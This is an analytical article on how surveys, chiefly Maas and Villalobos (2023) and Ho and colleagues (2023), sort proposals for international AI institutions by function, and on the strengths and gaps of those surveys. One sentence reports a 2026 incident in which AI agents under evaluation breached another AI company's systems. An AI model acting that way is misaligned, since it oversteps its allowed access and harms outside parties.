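# Surveys that sort proposals for international AI institutions by function

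## Proposals for international AI institutions and why surveys sort them by function

International AI institutions are bodies through which states would jointly study, regulate or develop artificial intelligence, or share its benefits. Most of them have been proposed but not created. Since the early 2010s, academics, officials, companies and campaigners have published dozens of proposals, and several authors have tried to classify them. One of the most detailed attempts is a literature review by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos (2023), *International AI Institutions*, which sorts 49 proposals into seven categories by the function each body would serve.

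### What counts as an international institution

Maas and Villalobos use "international institution" and "international organization" interchangeably and in a broad sense. The terms cover formal organizations that states found through a constituent document, such as the World Trade Organization. They also cover treaty secretariats, such as the Biological Weapons Convention's small support unit, which only help states carry out a single agreement, and informal groups of states with no founding treaty, such as the G7 and G20.

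Including informal groups in a survey makes a large difference. In a chapter of Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a volume of case studies on older institutions, Julia Morse counts more than 300 formal international organizations and about 150 informal ones. Formal organizations multiplied during the Cold War. Since then, states have mostly preferred task forces, clubs and networks, and the number of informal bodies has more than doubled. These bodies have no legal status and often hardly any staff, but some have real power. The G7 started the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to coordinate policy against money laundering. The task force now publishes lists of countries that fall short of its standards, and banks elsewhere respond by imposing higher costs and delays on clients from those countries. A survey limited to treaty organizations would miss any proposal for a similar AI body.

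A proposal is a published suggestion for a specific new international body or arrangement for AI, whether or not anyone has acted on it. A function is one task the body would perform, such as setting standards or monitoring compliance. A role is a survey's category for proposals with the same main purpose. For example, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whether jurisdictions meet international standards of oversight, and would offer monitoring to governments that cannot yet do their own. This proposal has at least two functions, but Maas and Villalobos file it under one role, the coordination of policy and regulation. They call a role a "model", but people also use that word for the older body that a proposal imitates. "Precedent" is a clearer word for the older body.

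### From a 2013 treaty idea to the surge of 2023

International debate about AI began with weapons. Campaigners pressed for limits on "killer robots" from 2009, and states began discussing the subject under a UN convention on conventional weapons in 2014, according to the timeline in Maas (2024), *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a set of lecture slides. Broader institutional proposals were scarce. Grant Wilson made an early one in 2013, suggesting an Emerging Technologies Treaty under which a body of experts would decide whether there were reasonable grounds for concern about AI or another line of research. If so, states would have to regulate or temporarily prohibit it.

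For some years after that, most effort went into writing principles. Maas counts more than 160 sets of AI ethics principles from 2015 onwards, none of which needed a new body. In 2018, France and Canada wanted to create one, an intergovernmental panel on AI modelled on the UN's climate panel. The result, in 2020, was instead the Global Partnership on AI, a non-binding group that began with 14 countries and the European Union.

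Proposals for international AI institutions surged in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. That spring three cofounders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for something like the International Atomic Energy Agency to govern "superintelligence", and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon backed the idea. Others proposed bodies modelled on the UN's climate panel or its aviation agency. A Carnegie Endowment paper, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), recounts this sequence and adds that within a year the search for a single institution had faded. It predicts a "regime complex" instead, a collection of overlapping institutions with none in charge of the rest. In September 2024 a UN advisory body of outside experts likewise declined to recommend an international AI agency for the time being, though its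 final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), listed the functions one might have if the risks grew.

Maas and Villalobos published their survey in September 2023, while new proposals were still appearing. Many of the proposals they sorted were only months old, and many responded to the same few comparisons then in circulation.

### Five approaches, of which the surveys cover mainly one

Founding a new body is only one way to govern AI across borders. Maas and Villalobos distinguish five approaches. In the first, a state regulates at home and relies on the effects abroad, without international negotiation. Export controls on AI chips affect other countries directly, while other rules spread through the market. In the "Brussels Effect", for example, companies that want to sell in Europe adopt European rules elsewhere too.

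The second approach is to apply existing international law. Many international lawyers hold that human rights law, the law of armed conflict and the doctrine of state responsibility already cover AI, much as older law came to cover submarines and cyberwar. Maas grants that these norms are widely accepted and not tied to any technology, but finds that they are vague, that their application to AI is contested, and that courts are slow to settle it.

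Those who take the third approach concede that the law has a gap and want existing bodies to fill it. For instance, the G20 could add a coordinating committee on AI, or the UN's telecommunication and shipping agencies could extend work they already do. The fourth approach is to create new institutions modelled on past or present ones. The fifth is to create new kinds of institution. One suggestion is "regulatory markets", in which governments would license private regulators to compete to oversee AI companies. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023), a working paper from the United Nations University, says that no existing institutional model can be "copy-pasted" to deal with the risks of the most advanced AI, which is a reason to look beyond the fourth approach. Maas's slides put novel institutions outside the range of politically acceptable ideas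 unless there is a historical shock.

The surveys deal mainly with the fourth approach. Maas and Villalobos state that they focus on it and cover the fifth to a lesser extent. The Carnegie paper falls under both the third and the fourth, since its authors expect governments to extend the mandates of existing institutions more often than they build new ones.

Maas cites research by Bernhard Reinsberg and Oliver Westerwinter that helps explain why so many proposals copy existing institutions. They found that states designing a new organization borrow features from existing ones with overlapping members and tasks. Borrowing takes fewer resources and reduces uncertainty for designers who cannot foresee everything. But the same slides list reasons why states may prefer not to create anything new, and Maas and Villalobos warn that strong trends push governments toward the second and third approaches.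 A large number of proposals in one survey category is therefore evidence of what authors like to propose, but only weak evidence of what governments will build.

### The precedents that recur

Seven precedents come up again and again:

- The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate science for governments and avoids prescribing policy.
- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which the IAEA's *History* traces to a 1953 speech by President Eisenhower, has since 1957 promoted peaceful nuclear technology and checked that civilian programs do not feed weapons.
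- The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the UN agency through which 193 countries cooperate on civil aviation, including its safety standards.
- CERN is the European particle physics laboratory, for which member states pool money, talent and equipment.
- The Financial Stability Board coordinates national financial authorities and, under the Financial Stability Board's *FSB Charter*, assesses weak points in the world's financial system.
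- Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, is a public-private partnership that helps poorer countries obtain vaccines.
- The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is an agreement and not a body: states without nuclear weapons forgo them and accept IAEA safeguards, and gain access to civilian nuclear technology.

None of these institutions is a close model for AI. The United Nations report points out that the IAEA's bargain concerned weapons that are expensive to make and hard to hide, while AI weapons will probably be cheap and easy to hide. General-purpose AI also lacks aviation's clear line between civilian and military uses. CERN does fundamental physics in a shared facility, whereas AI, according to the report, calls for a more distributed approach.

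### Why sort by function

In 2023, much of the public debate roughly sorted proposals by precedent, but one precedent can serve several functions. Maas and Villalobos cite the IAEA as an example of three separate roles: coordinating regulation, verifying compliance, and giving countries conditional access to a resource through its nuclear fuel bank. So two people who ask for "an IAEA for AI" may want different things. OpenAI's founders had inspections and audits in mind. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, wanted safety controls too, but they also invoked the agency as a way of sharing AI's benefits with poorer countries.

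Names are also a poor guide to what a proposed institution would do. Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith proposed an International AI Organisation that would be a discussion forum in a neutral country and rely, at least at first, on non-binding standards. Trager's group later used almost the same name for an organisation backed by trade barriers.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), published in July by Lewis Ho and colleagues, first identified functions that might be needed internationally and then grouped them into institutions. The idea caught on. After a workshop with experts on the older bodies, the editors of the Microsoft volume concluded that the question should be less which analogy fits best and more which functions AI needs. The UN advisory body gave nearly the same advice. The two conclusions are not fully independent, since Natasha Crampton, who co-signed the Microsoft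 foreword, also sat on the UN body in a personal capacity.

Sorting proposals by function hides who would belong to each institution. One proposal in the Maas and Villalobos review is for a research institute run by the United States and like-minded allies, and another is for a research organization under the United Nations. Both count as joint research, though they would be quite different diplomatically. The review also does not discuss any pattern in where authors would house their new bodies.

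### Three tests of a classification

Whether a proposal is wise and whether a survey has sorted it well are separate matters. For the sorting, three tests are useful.

A proposal whose functions belong to two or more roles is a hybrid, and hybrids are common. Ho and colleagues' Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and help governments implement them, and it could also monitor compliance. Maas and Villalobos discuss it in their review under both coordination and enforcement. Listing a hybrid under each of its roles is reasonable and even helpful as description, but the totals for the roles can then add up to more than the number of proposals. The totals also depend on whether the unit counted is a paper, a named body, or each part of a larger package. For example, Ho and colleagues' one paper contains four named bodies, which appear in five places in the review.

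Maas and Villalobos list thirteen kinds of organization that they do not address because few people have proposed them for AI, among them courts, military alliances and cartels such as OPEC. They also leave out treaties that create no institution. Their survey does cover confidence-building measures, which are steps states take to make their conduct more transparent or predictable to each other. A strict reading of the survey's inclusion rule would have excluded these measures because many of them, as Maas and Villalobos acknowledge, involve no distinct body.

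Researchers who classify documents often have two people sort the same items separately, then measure how far they agree. Where category definitions overlap, agreement may be poor even if the finished table looks tidy. The proposed Multilateral AGI Consortium suggests that this is a real risk here. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) The consortium would run the world's only advanced AI facility, alongside a global moratorium on systems above a certain size. The review lists it under joint research, while Maas's slides, from seven months later, list it under both joint research and enforcement. Slides are a looser format than a literature review, and either placement is defensible, since a research monopoly works only if someone stops everyone else from doing the same research.

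## Ho and others, 2023: eight functions grouped into four institutions

*International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Lewis Ho and ten colleagues, starts from needs, while Maas and Villalobos's review starts from published proposals. In *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, a post for Google DeepMind, Ho (2023) describes the method as three questions: which benefits and risks call for international management, which functions they require, and which organizations can best provide those functions.

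The authors use "advanced AI" to mean highly capable, general-purpose systems, a narrower subject than the review's. Three of the eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind, one worked at OpenAI and another did contract work for OpenAI. Some of the institutions they describe would oversee these companies.

### From four objectives to eight functions

Ho and others group the needs under four objectives. The first is to spread beneficial technology, because the societies with most to gain from AI may lack the computing power, infrastructure or trained people to use it. The second is to harmonize regulation, because developers may refuse to export to countries whose rules are inconsistent or unsuitable. The third is to ensure safe development and use, which is an international matter because accidents and misuse in one country can harm people in another, whatever laws the second country has. The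 fourth is to manage geopolitical risk factors, above all the temptation for states to regulate too little to keep up with rivals.

Ho and colleagues derive eight functions from these objectives. Four concern the research, development and diffusion of technology: supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day), and distributing access to such systems, which includes education and infrastructure. The other four concern rulemaking and enforcement: setting safety standards, helping countries implement them, monitoring compliance through audits, certificates or licences, and controlling inputs, which means managing or monitoring the models, computing power and data that go into dangerous systems.

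The central table of the paper asks of each function whether it would serve each objective. Here it is turned on its side, with the institution that would perform each function in the last column:

| Function | Spreading technology | Harmonizing regulation | Safe development and use | Geopolitical risk | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | No | No | Maybe | No | AI Safety Project |
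| Consensus on opportunities and risks | Yes | No | Yes | No | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Developing frontier AI | Maybe | No | Maybe | Maybe | Frontier AI Collaborative |
| Distributing access | Yes | No | Maybe | Maybe | Frontier AI Collaborative |
| Setting standards | No | Yes | Yes | No | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Supporting implementation | No | Yes | Yes | No | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
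| Monitoring compliance | No | No | Maybe | Yes | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Controlling inputs | No | No | Maybe | Yes | Advanced AI Governance Organization |

Ho and others give monitoring compliance, for example, a "yes" for geopolitical risk, because a state that fears falling behind has a reason to undercut the rules that other states follow. They give it only a "maybe" for safe development. They then looked for organizations that already did this job and found little international oversight or certification of AI. That left a gap for a new or existing institution to fill, and they assigned the job to the Governance Organization. The gap remains. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General urged states to agree within a year on a framework for AI risks with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*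 (2026).

In 2023 Ho and colleagues identified existing efforts for only three of the eight functions. The OECD, the G7, the Global Partnership on AI and the UN's telecommunication agency were working to build consensus. Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, had begun developing standards. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands were restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

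Of the table's 32 answers, nine are "yes", fifteen are "no" and eight are "maybe", and the reasons for the "maybe" answers vary. Safety research would help if an international effort made it faster or spread its results more widely. Controlling inputs may become worthwhile in the longer term if progress puts dangerous systems within reach of many more people. Developing AI jointly might persuade states to join a governance regime, but the authors call this speculative. Safety research has only one "maybe" and no "yes", yet one of the four institutions is devoted entirely to it.

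### The four institutions

The Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to assess what is known about advanced AI, including its uses for development, its dangerous capabilities and the effects of regulation on innovation. Its precedents are the IPCC, a similar body for biodiversity, and the panel that studies ozone depletion under the Montreal Protocol. The case for it is that experts disagree widely and some risks may require action before they materialize.

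Ho and colleagues see two difficulties. First, there is not much research to assess. The latest IPCC assessment was written by 234 scientists and drew on some 14,000 papers, and AI risk has no comparable literature. Second, if governments nominate the experts, as they do for the IPCC, political interests may influence the work, because there is no mature discipline like climate science to limit them. Broad representation helps legitimacy but may make agreement harder. They conclude that the aim is worthwhile in most circumstances, but that lighter and less official panels may cope better with the pace of change.

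A body much like the Commission now exists. The UN General Assembly created the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by a resolution of August 2025. Yoshua Bengio, one of Ho's co-authors, is a co-chair. The panel released a preliminary report in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), and its first thematic brief that September, according to the panel's own *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief dealt with an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. So an official panel with members from every region can work fairly quickly, though getting governments to accept its findings is harder.

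Ho and others cite ICAO, the IAEA and the Financial Action Task Force as precedents for the Advanced AI Governance Organization. The organization could monitor through self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement, or by checking whether countries have adopted good regulations, as the task force and ICAO do. Most intrusively, it could inspect large data centers.

Standard-setting is slow, however, and AI changes fast. Billions of people already use AI, so it would be hard to decide which systems are dangerous enough to regulate. Getting states to join may be the greatest difficulty. Ho and others suggest offering members access to AI or computing power, or having states refuse AI imports from uncertified countries, much as they close their airspace to flights from countries without ICAO certification. With stricter agreements, states may fear that rivals will cheat or that inspectors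 will learn their secrets. Ho and others note that negotiations over verification were fraught for the Chemical Weapons Convention and unsuccessful for the Biological Weapons Convention. A club of like-minded countries could decide more quickly, but might make it harder to bring in the others later.

The Frontier AI Collaborative would be a partnership between governments and companies that acquires or develops AI systems and distributes them. One possible purpose is development. Like Gavi or the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, it would serve people whom the market neglects, for instance with systems that work in their languages. A second, more speculative purpose is to offer its technology to countries that accept a governance regime, and to use its own systems to repair security flaws or detect misuse. The paper's analogies for this second purpose are the IAEA's fuel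 bank and the Atomic Development Authority, an international owner of nuclear technology that diplomats discussed after the Second World War but never created.

Both purposes face obstacles. Lack of access is only one of the barriers that keep poorer societies from benefiting, so a Collaborative would also need to invest in education, infrastructure and local business, and Ho and colleagues doubt that it would work better than other forms of development aid. It might also spread dangerous technology, especially if it distributes systems strong enough to defend against other AI. Some recent plans are more modest. Participants at a summit in Barbados in November 2026 called for shared regional pools of AI chips, Xinhua reports, which would supply computing power but not models. China's proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization would also put access and development first,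 but its plan is less complete. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues found in June 2026 that it had a name, a host city and a statement of purpose, but no specified way to carry out that purpose yet.

The AI Safety Project would gather leading researchers and give them engineers, computing power and access to companies' models, so that they could work on making AI reliable and hard to misuse. Its precedents are CERN and ITER, the international fusion experiment. Those are collaborations between governments, but the authors want companies and civil society to take part in this project as well. Their main worry is that it would draw safety researchers away from the companies that build AI systems, though dual appointments might help. Companies may also refuse access, since anyone who can study a model closely may be able to copy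 it. Some research needs less access. Outsiders can develop tests of a model through its ordinary interface, and researchers who study the internal workings of models can often use older ones. The authors leave open whether such a project is the best way to do the research.

### Why these four?

Ho and colleagues group the functions so that those within each institution reinforce one another and each institution has precedents. Developing and distributing AI belong together because an organization needs systems before it can share them, and standards are easier to adopt when those who write them also help regulators apply them. But the paper also describes links between institutions that look just as strong. It calls the Commission and the Safety Project "an obvious pairing" because either could take on the other's work. The Collaborative would probably do safety research anyway and could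 grow into a Safety Project. It could also supply the reward for accepting the Governance Organization's standards.

The table casts further doubt on treating the Governance Organization as a single institution. Setting standards and supporting implementation have the same four answers, and so do monitoring compliance and controlling inputs, but the only objective the two pairs might share is safe development. The objectives alone would suggest two institutions, one to harmonize rules and the other to police them. Ho and others come close to saying so, because they give the Organization two separate objectives and the weight of each depends on the problem at hand. Maas and Villalobos make about the same division when they discuss the Organization under both coordination and enforcement.

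Of the eight functions, controlling inputs fits the grouping worst. The table assigns it to the Governance Organization, but the paper's description of that institution covers only standards, implementation and monitoring. That description mentions computing power mainly as a reward for joining, or as something that makes large AI projects easier to detect. Computing power is more prominent in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which examines how governments could be confident that frontier AI will not threaten their security. It also arrives at four institutions: domestic regulation, an International AI Agency, a Secure Chips Agreement, and a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies. Chips have a separate agreement in this set, which has no scientific panel.

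Precedents also give only loose guidance on how to group the functions. Since the IAEA is a precedent for both the Governance Organization and the Collaborative, its history could equally support merging them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts Ho and others' paper among several that combine features of different precedents. Guey and colleagues cite a study by Geith and others of more than a hundred existing institutions in AI governance, which found them only weakly differentiated by function.

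Ho and others claim little for their grouping, so none of this refutes the paper. They call the four institutions "idealized models", say that existing organizations could do the work, and do not argue that their arrangement is the most promising. In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos sketch four other combinations. One of them, an "integrated regulator", resembles the Governance Organization. Another would combine scientific consensus-building, joint research and the sharing of scientific benefits, which Ho and others divide among the Commission, the Safety Project and the Collaborative.

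Ho and colleagues also say that their list of functions is not exhaustive. It omits emergency response, which Maas and Villalobos treat as a separate role. The paper also has no fixed test for whether a function needs international action. *What should be internationalised in AI governance?* provides one, judging nine policy areas by four factors: effects across borders, the chance for companies to move to laxer countries, differences in governments' capacity, and the need for systems or rules to work together. It finds strong benefits from internationalization for model evaluations, incident monitoring and the oversight of computing providers, among others, but lower or mixed benefits for chip distribution and data privacy. These areas are narrower than Ho and colleagues' functions, and a broad function such as controlling inputs may include some work that needs an international body and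 some that does not.

### What the method cannot count

Some later readers treat the scheme as a set of recommendations. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the paper as a proposal to create four bodies, and Maas and Villalobos also treat all four as proposals.

Ho and colleagues did not survey proposals, but they cite earlier discussions and proposals for each institution: two for the Commission, five for the Governance Organization, four for the Collaborative and two for the Safety Project. These counts don't measure popularity, because three of the four lists are explicitly examples and the paper had no inclusion rule for deciding which proposals to cite. Ho and colleagues included a function in their table because they think the world may need it, regardless of how many people, if any, had proposed a body for it.

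## How Maas and Villalobos arrived at seven roles

Maas and Villalobos started from published proposals, so their results depend on which ones they included. *International AI Institutions* uses the rule that a proposal should involve creating a new international institution for AI. Maas and Villalobos justify this focus by arguing that new institutions might cope better with the novelty and high stakes of advanced AI, and that the political climate in 2023 seemed unusually favorable, with governments, international organizations and leading AI companies all voicing support.

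The rule most visibly reduces the number of proposals listed under political norm-setting, because many authors in that area want to put AI on the agenda of an existing body, such as the G20. That role can look neglected in the survey just because existing institutions already do this work. The rule also explains why Maas and Villalobos mention the idea of an AI ethics and safety unit inside the International Electrotechnical Commission only when they discuss precedents.

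The rule is harder to apply to some proposals. Two are for European bodies, an EU agency and a research "megaproject", which are international only in a regional sense. Treaties are harder still to classify. Maas and Villalobos set aside treaties that create no institution, but their list of treaty proposals for future study includes Wilson's Emerging Technologies Treaty, which they have already filed under enforcement. That treaty does qualify as a proposal for an institution, since it would establish a body of experts. Two months later, in *Advanced AI governance*, a much broader review of the field, Maas (2023) listed both this treaty and a "Benevolent AGI Treaty", which the earlier review treats as joint research, under multilateral agreements rather than institutions. Maas notes there that some of these treaties would create an institution and some would not.

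### Three definitions and a template

Maas and Villalobos define a "model" as "the general cluster of institutions under discussion", a "function" as a model's purpose or role, and "AI proposals" as the precise institutional models that people propose for AI. "Model" therefore means a whole category in the first definition and a single design in the last. They also use "function" at two levels. Coordination is the function of one category, and certifying industries and helping states carry out policy are "subsidiary functions" within it.

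Maas and Villalobos describe each role in the same five parts: its functions, common precedents, underexplored precedents, proposals for AI, and critiques. This makes the roles easy to compare, but the parts are different kinds of evidence. The common precedents and the proposals come from other people's writing, while the underexplored precedents are mostly Maas and Villalobos's own suggestions, such as LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory, as an example of joint research.

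Maas and Villalobos give no threshold for "common" or "underexplored". They list the standards body ISO among the underexplored precedents for norm-setting, but a few lines later they use it as an example of the existing bodies that many authors would entrust with AI.

Maas and Villalobos found few critiques of emergency response, so they offer a possible one themselves: an institution that responds after a dangerous system is already in use may be too slow. For four of the seven roles, they cite Ho and colleagues, who were describing weaknesses in their own four proposed institutions. A role may have few critiques because it has received little scrutiny rather than because it held up well.

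### Where the categories came from

In their abstract, Maas and Villalobos describe the seven models as ones that scholars and practitioners have offered. This probably means that others had proposed bodies of each kind and that Maas and Villalobos grouped them, because in the main text they name proposers for every role but credit nobody with the seven-part classification. It could also mean that someone else had devised the classification. Maas and Villalobos do not explain in the main text how they got from the proposals to seven groups.

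Five of the seven roles could come from Ho and colleagues' paper, published two months earlier. Its Commission corresponds to scientific consensus-building, its Safety Project to joint research, its Collaborative to the distribution of benefits, and its Governance Organization to both coordination and enforcement. The other two roles are political norm-setting, which the G7 and the OECD were already doing for AI, and emergency response. But these similarities don't show that Maas and Villalobos drew on the paper. They could equally have started from a general typology of international organizations and kept only the kinds that people had proposed for AI. The long list of bodies they set aside makes this quite plausible.

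Maas and Villalobos's main text lists no databases, search terms or cutoff date. It also gives no rule for assigning a proposal to a role and doesn't indicate that a second person independently repeated the sorting.

In a systematic review, Maas and Villalobos would have decided in advance where to search, which terms to use, and what would count as relevant. They would have recorded how many documents they found and why they discarded the ones they did not use. They would also have reported how often two independent coders agreed, usually with a statistic that corrects for chance agreement.

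A documented search would help show whether proposals for emergency response are scarce or were just harder to find. It would also show whether the reviewers looked for proposals in languages other than English, such as Chinese. Having a second person classify the proposals independently would be even more useful. If two careful readers often disagreed about whether a body belongs under coordination or enforcement, the boundary between those roles would need a better definition.

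A systematic search confined to academic databases would have missed some of the best-known proposals. OpenAI's founders, for example, published their call for an international authority on the company's website, and campaign groups also publish on their own sites. Maas and Villalobos's looser approach probably suited the literature of 2023 better, but readers cannot repeat it.

A review can be more explicit about what it includes without a full protocol. *Advanced AI governance*, by Maas, sets out four criteria, any one of which qualifies a work for inclusion. The broadest admits research on other technologies if it has lessons for advanced AI. Maas also warns that the review omits most unpublished work and estimates that it captures at best about 70% of the research on many questions, and probably less. The 70% is a personal estimate with no calculation behind it, but it gives readers some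 idea of how much the review may be missing. It does not apply to the institutional survey.

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which classifies institutions that pool AI resources, explains how it arrived at its categories. It derives them by moving back and forth between theory, chiefly Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources, and the institutions being classified. It aims for categories that have a conceptual basis, are distinct enough to sort by, and are broad enough to cover the field. It also states that one institution may belong to several of its five resource layers (data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy). Readers who disagree with the classification can therefore dispute a particular step in how it was made, whereas with the seven roles they can dispute only the result.

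### The kinds of body without a role

Maas and Villalobos give examples of the thirteen kinds of organization that they leave out as rarely proposed, and they add that the list is incomplete:

| Kind of organization | An example |
|---|---|
| International non-governmental organizations | Amnesty International |
| Political and economic unions | ASEAN |
| Military alliances | NATO |
| International courts and tribunals | International Criminal Court |
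| Bodies that settle disputes between states | Permanent Court of Arbitration |
| Cartels | OPEC |
| Organizations that carry out policy or deliver services | UN Development Programme |
| Data-gathering organizations | World Meteorological Organization |
| Disaster relief organizations | World Food Programme |
| Training organizations | UN Institute for Training and Research |
| Organizations that promote norms | UNESCO's World Heritage program |
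| Organizations that raise awareness | UNAIDS |
| Organizations that support other organizations | UN Office for Project Services |

This list sorts institutions partly by function and partly by other criteria. A non-governmental organization is a legal type, and a union like ASEAN can perform almost any function. Some of the kinds also overlap with the seven roles. The World Meteorological Organization is on the list for its data, but Maas and Villalobos also include it among the underexplored precedents for scientific consensus-building. The list also includes training organizations, but they place a proposed International Academy for AI Law and Regulation under political norm-setting.

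Emergency response became a role with only two proposals, so a function did not need many to qualify. Training academies might have become an eighth role if two more authors had proposed them before September 2023. The seven roles are therefore best read as a record of what people had proposed by then, rather than a list of what international institutions can do.

Maas used the same seven categories again in April 2024, with slightly different names for some, and placed a new French proposal for a World AI Organisation under political norm-setting. This is modest evidence that the categories are durable, since Maas had helped to design them.

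### 47 proposals or 49

On September 27, 2023, Maas posted a summary of *International AI Institutions* on the Effective Altruism Forum. According to the summary, the survey covers 47 proposals, "more than" 33 common precedents and 22 underexplored ones. In the later web version, the totals are 49, 35 and 24.

One added proposal explains part of the difference. The table in the forum summary has 48 entries, but Ho and colleagues' Advanced AI Governance Organization appears twice, so the table lists 47 distinct proposals. The web version adds a Global AI Observatory, which would keep a database of AI incidents and publish an annual report on the state of AI. This brings the total to 48. Maas and Villalobos either added one more proposal or began to count the Governance Organization twice, but it is unclear from their main text which they did.

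The extra precedents are harder to identify because the web version discusses several that are missing from the forum table, including ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names. The table has 56 entries for precedents, or 55 if "Gavi" and "Vaccine Alliance", two names for one organization, count once. That matches the original figures of 33 plus 22. But the 55 entries cover only 50 different precedents, because the IAEA appears four times, and the International Maritime Organization and the never-created Atomic Development Authority appear twice each. Maas and Villalobos therefore seem to have counted a precedent again in every role where it appeared, but counted each proposal only once.

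What counts as one proposal also varies. A plan for governing language data has two entries, one for the overall structure and one for an organization inside it, while a proposed UN Framework Convention on AI with three supporting bodies has only one. The single entry for an International AI Safety Agency covers separate proposals by the Elders and by PauseAI, a campaign group. Other equally sensible choices could easily have made the total several higher or lower, so the increase from 47 to 49 is not evidence that the field had grown.

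The number of proposals was still growing. By November 2023 Maas could cite two from late October, one for an international consortium to evaluate the large-scale risks of AI and one for a Global Organization for High-Risk Artificial Intelligence.

### Most proposals are vague

The main finding in Maas and Villalobos's conclusion is that proposals are usually vague and do not develop the specific attributes an institution would need to secure AI's benefits and limit its risks.

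Maas and Villalobos do not say how many proposals are vague or how they judged vagueness, but the proposals clearly differ in detail. Gutierrez specifies a forum of member states that decides by supermajority, a permanent secretariat, and an arbitration board where developers can contest warnings about their systems. Webb's plan, which also counts as one proposal, is for a Global Alliance on Intelligence Augmentation that, as the review describes it, would bring together experts from different fields to set best practices.

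Maas and Villalobos could have measured how vague the proposals are by recording which ones answer each of the questions in their introduction: whether an institution should be centralized, whether states should establish it formally, whether it should decide by consensus or majority, and how it should update its mandate. Without that record, the vagueness of the proposals remains a general impression.

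If the impression is right, it also weakens the classification, because a reviewer can't sort a body by its main purpose without knowing what the body would do. When a proposal contains little more than a name and a comparison with the IAEA, the reviewer has to guess, and may choose a role based more on what the IAEA does than on any function the proposal's author had in mind.

### Should governments create new institutions at all?

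Some critics reject the survey's premise, arguing that powerful new institutions for AI are unlikely to succeed and that governments should strengthen the ones they have. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argues that attempts to consolidate international AI governance are premature and that the present decentralized efforts are better suited to such a complex and fast-moving technology. This is an argument against centralization, but a decentralized network could still include new bodies.

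*Global AI Governance and the United Nations* argues that because a few countries and companies hold most of the world's AI capabilities, a research project like CERN might work better if it were run by technologically advanced, like-minded countries, or by companies and research institutions with government money. It says the UN would do more good in technical standards and ethics, where it has experience. This also leaves room for a new institution, provided that it is outside the UN.

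Maas and Villalobos concede that their focus on new institutions does not mean these are easier to create or more feasible than the alternatives. They think proposals that imitate organizations founded decades ago may underestimate how much global governance has changed since. They point to a shift in American policy from treaties to non-binding agreements, and to concern that international organizations matter less than they used to. Maas adds that new institutions take a long time to become powerful. The IAEA dates from 1957, but its verification powers did not expand significantly until 1997.

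There is also a case for creating new institutions early. Maas recalls that the American diplomat George Kennan proposed an International Environmental Agency in 1970. Governments did not create it, and international environmental law is still fragmented. If the first structure states choose is hard to change later, relying on bodies designed for other purposes also has long-term drawbacks.

Events since 2023 partly support each side. According to the OECD's *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the UN's new scientific panel came out of intergovernmental negotiations and wide consultation, so governments can still agree to found a body for AI. But the panel's job is to inform international deliberations, not to regulate, so the objection to powerful institutions still looks strong.

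The seven roles would be useful even if the critics were right, because someone who wants to strengthen existing organizations still has to decide which of them should assess the science, check compliance or respond to an emergency.

### How later work uses the review

Later authors mostly cite the review as a guide to the literature. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which examines proposals for agreements published since 2023, refers readers to the review in a footnote for proposed institutions. In *Advanced AI governance*, Maas also refers readers to the review as the more detailed treatment. These citations suggest that the collection is useful, but they do not test its categories.

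The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* relies more heavily on Maas and Villalobos's review, naming it as one of three main comparative analyses behind its own seven "building blocks" for international governance. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. Two of its blocks, emergency response and benefit sharing, closely match roles in the review. This agreement is not fully independent, because Maas and Villalobos also co-wrote another of the three analyses, and their review had discussed a proposal by the institute.

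## What the review files under scientific consensus, political norms and regulatory coordination

The first three of Maas and Villalobos's seven roles follow a rough sequence in which governments agree on the facts about AI, then agree on what to do about them, and then align their rules. Many of the proposals cover more than one of these steps, and several would need a new institution only if no existing one could do the job.

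### Scientific consensus-building

A body in this role makes policymakers and the public more aware of an issue and establishes what scientists agree on. In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos add that such a body does not seek international agreement on a response or recommend regulations. A panel that estimates how many jobs AI will displace fits this role. The restriction excludes a forum where governments discuss what to do for the people who lose those jobs, which would be political norm-setting.

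Kemp, Cihon and colleagues proposed an Intergovernmental Panel on AI in *UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, their advice to a group that the UN Secretary-General set up in 2018. The proposed panel would measure what AI systems can do across a range of mental and economic tasks, assess how algorithms contribute to decisions, and forecast effects on employment. It would publish an assessment every three years and quicker reports on special issues. Kemp and colleagues also wanted the principles governing AI to be open to revision every three years, so each revision could draw on a recent assessment.

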